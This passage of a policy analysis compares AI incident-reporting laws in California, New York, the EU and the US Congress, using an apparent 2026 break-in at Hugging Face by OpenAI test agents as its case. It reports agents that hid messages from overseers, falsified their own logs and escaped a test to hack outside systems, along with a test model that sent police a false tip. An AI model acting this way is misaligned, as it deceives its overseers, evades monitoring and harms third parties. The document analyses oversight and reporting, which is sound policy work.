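California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows at the start of 2027. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act sets the reporting duty for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds the details.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model | Essentially the same | A "serious incident", such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property |
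| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives it | The state's emergency office | A new state office, DIGIT | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public sees | An annual anonymous summary | An annual report from the state office | No routine publication |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour deadline as New York's and essentially the same definition. China's older rules require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report to the authorities, so they are more about controlling information than about dangerous models.

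California's threshold for reporting is high. The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, the incident must be reported only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

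The reports differ in content as well as in what triggers them. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a Californian report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. Under the EU code, companies must give a timeline, the chain of events, the model's role in them, the company's corrections and a root cause analysis. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Engineers could learn much more from the European report, but those at other companies won't normally see it.

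Californians won't see individual reports either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies. This secrecy may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but rival developers can't learn from a report unless officials issue a warning.

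California has a second reporting channel that could reveal problems earlier. Large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are also confidential, and they describe a company's view of a risk, so they may leave out some of the things that went wrong.

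### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face was the first big test of these laws. On 10 August a deputy director of California's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured. The office later said that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

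The clause on deception is less clear. The agents had left hidden messages for each other and falsified parts of their own logs. They did this during a test, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. The state would still have had to conclude that the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and a company deciding whether to report itself has an interest in concluding that it did not.

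OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Officials there judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation under the AI Act. The investigation's legal basis is uncertain, and Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act required a report at all. The incident caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. California's attorney general has also announced an investigation, but not under the state's reporting law.

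A law can leave a company in control of what investigators examine. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation, and they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

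California's 15-day deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so it doesn't help when discovery is slow. In July 2026 an Anthropic test model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Even if the law had covered this incident, a report more than two months after the tip could still have met the deadline. A shorter deadline would not have helped, but a duty to monitor test models closely might have led the company to discover the tip sooner.

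Companies have also been slow to report incidents after discovering them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised, saying it should have shared early findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. None of these breakouts clearly met California's threshold or the nearly identical ones that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027.

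### The White House process

In early September, the federal government had no public process for reporting AI incidents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House's new framework for overseeing advanced models gave companies no way to publicly report incidents that happened before a model's release. The Hugging Face break-in was one such incident. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a non-binding White House accord on controls and audits.

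The visa applications brought a sharper response. In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report such behaviour and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, so it was unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

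The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the guidance's central idea, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past limits its operator had set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define near misses and ask companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and find the root cause before restarting.

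The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face would probably count under this federal definition. The hijacking of the coding agent Cline probably would not, because an outsider's hidden instruction caused it. The federal definition is therefore much broader than California's for agents that misbehave on their own, but companies don't have to use it.

The administration soon moved from threats to encouraging companies to report. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November meeting about letting banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo dated 7 December that gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the liability that comes with them.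 Companies would still have to fix the faults they reported.

This could help with only part of the problem. A federal agency can promise not to punish a company for what it reports, but it generally cannot stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing. If federal regulators accounted for half of the $2 million in the earlier example, full protection from them would still leave $1 million in expected costs, twice what the company gains by sharing. The memo also concerns cyber threats, so it would probably do little for a company whose chatbot had harmed a user.

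*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide those that happen. A government that wants both careful companies and frank reports has to protect the report while still holding the company responsible for the harm, as the law on aviation accident reports tries to do.

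### Proposals in Congress

Two bills from June 2026 take opposite approaches. H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and, like NASA in aviation, doesn't punish anyone. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST agree definitions with companies and researchers, create a national database of AI flaws, and report to Congress within three years.

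The bill would require NIST to build a database for flaws, but for incidents NIST would only bring people together to consider a process and assess whether tracking was useful and worth the cost. McGregor likes putting flaws first because he thinks governments should start with security, where officials already have experience and companies are less afraid of lawsuits. He advises governments to label such collections clearly as security data so that nobody mistakes them for a record of all harm.

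The bill's definition of a flaw is almost the same as the one Longpre and colleagues use for their shared reporting form, so its drafters may have drawn on that work. The bill cites no source, however, and both definitions may come from an earlier document.

H.R. 9477, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June, would make reporting compulsory. Developers of highly capable models would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about certain dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. PYMNTS reports that the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, the maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, each further day without a report would count as a new violation, and the reports would be protected from public disclosure.

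If the law imposed a penalty of $2 million a day, and one of the ten companies had only a 10% chance of being caught, it would expect to lose 0.1 × 8 × $2 million = $1.6 million by staying silent for eight days, slightly more than it would lose by publishing. A confidential report to the government should also create less legal risk than a public one. But the company's rivals would save nothing unless the government shared the lesson with them.

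Congress has been slow to act on the idea. A House committee approved a similar voluntary bill in September 2024, five days after its introduction, but the bill did not become law. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report AI breakouts.

### How broad should a duty be?

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. Most of them correspond to something that went wrong, or nearly did, at OpenAI:

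| Recommendation | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Staff noticed agents reaching the internet in May, weeks before the attack |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | The attack came from a test inside the company |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | OpenAI chose the investigators and limited what they examined |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents as the attackers |
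| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents had falsified parts of their logs |
| Test legal protection for early, frank reports | OpenAI's account could help anyone who sued it |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Two shutdown tools were still in development in August |

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to broad duties of this kind. He told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that sweeping rules would burden developers and require them to report unnecessary information, and that disclosure mandates sometimes backfire and produce little useful information. He would limit reports to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, and that this risk would make such a law hard to pass.

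The objection is strong for common failures. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots badly handled roughly 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If companies had to report each one, and officials spent ten minutes on each report, reading them all would take about 370 people a full year. A regulator would learn more from the failure rate, how the company measured it, and a small random sample of cases.

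The argument against compulsory reporting is weaker for rare events, such as an agent breaking out of a test. There have been so few that officials could read every report, and each may reveal a new weakness. Jeanmarie's plan reflects this difference by requiring companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats, while leaving reports of near misses and ordinary malfunctions voluntary. GovAI would require companies to report near misses too. That seems justified for breakouts, since the events of May and June at OpenAI would have been the most useful to know about.

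Even a well-designed law requiring developers to report failures would miss some. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that when people download a model and run it themselves, its developer can't see what goes wrong. They want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including companies that build agents from other developers' models. They also argue that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports less burdensome to file.

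So far there is little sign that narrow duties work better. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that no leading company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Neither California nor the EU appears to have published an official count of filings. California's emergency office is due to produce its first anonymous summary in 2027. If the office applies the threshold as it did to the Hugging Face break-in, the summary could contain no incidents.
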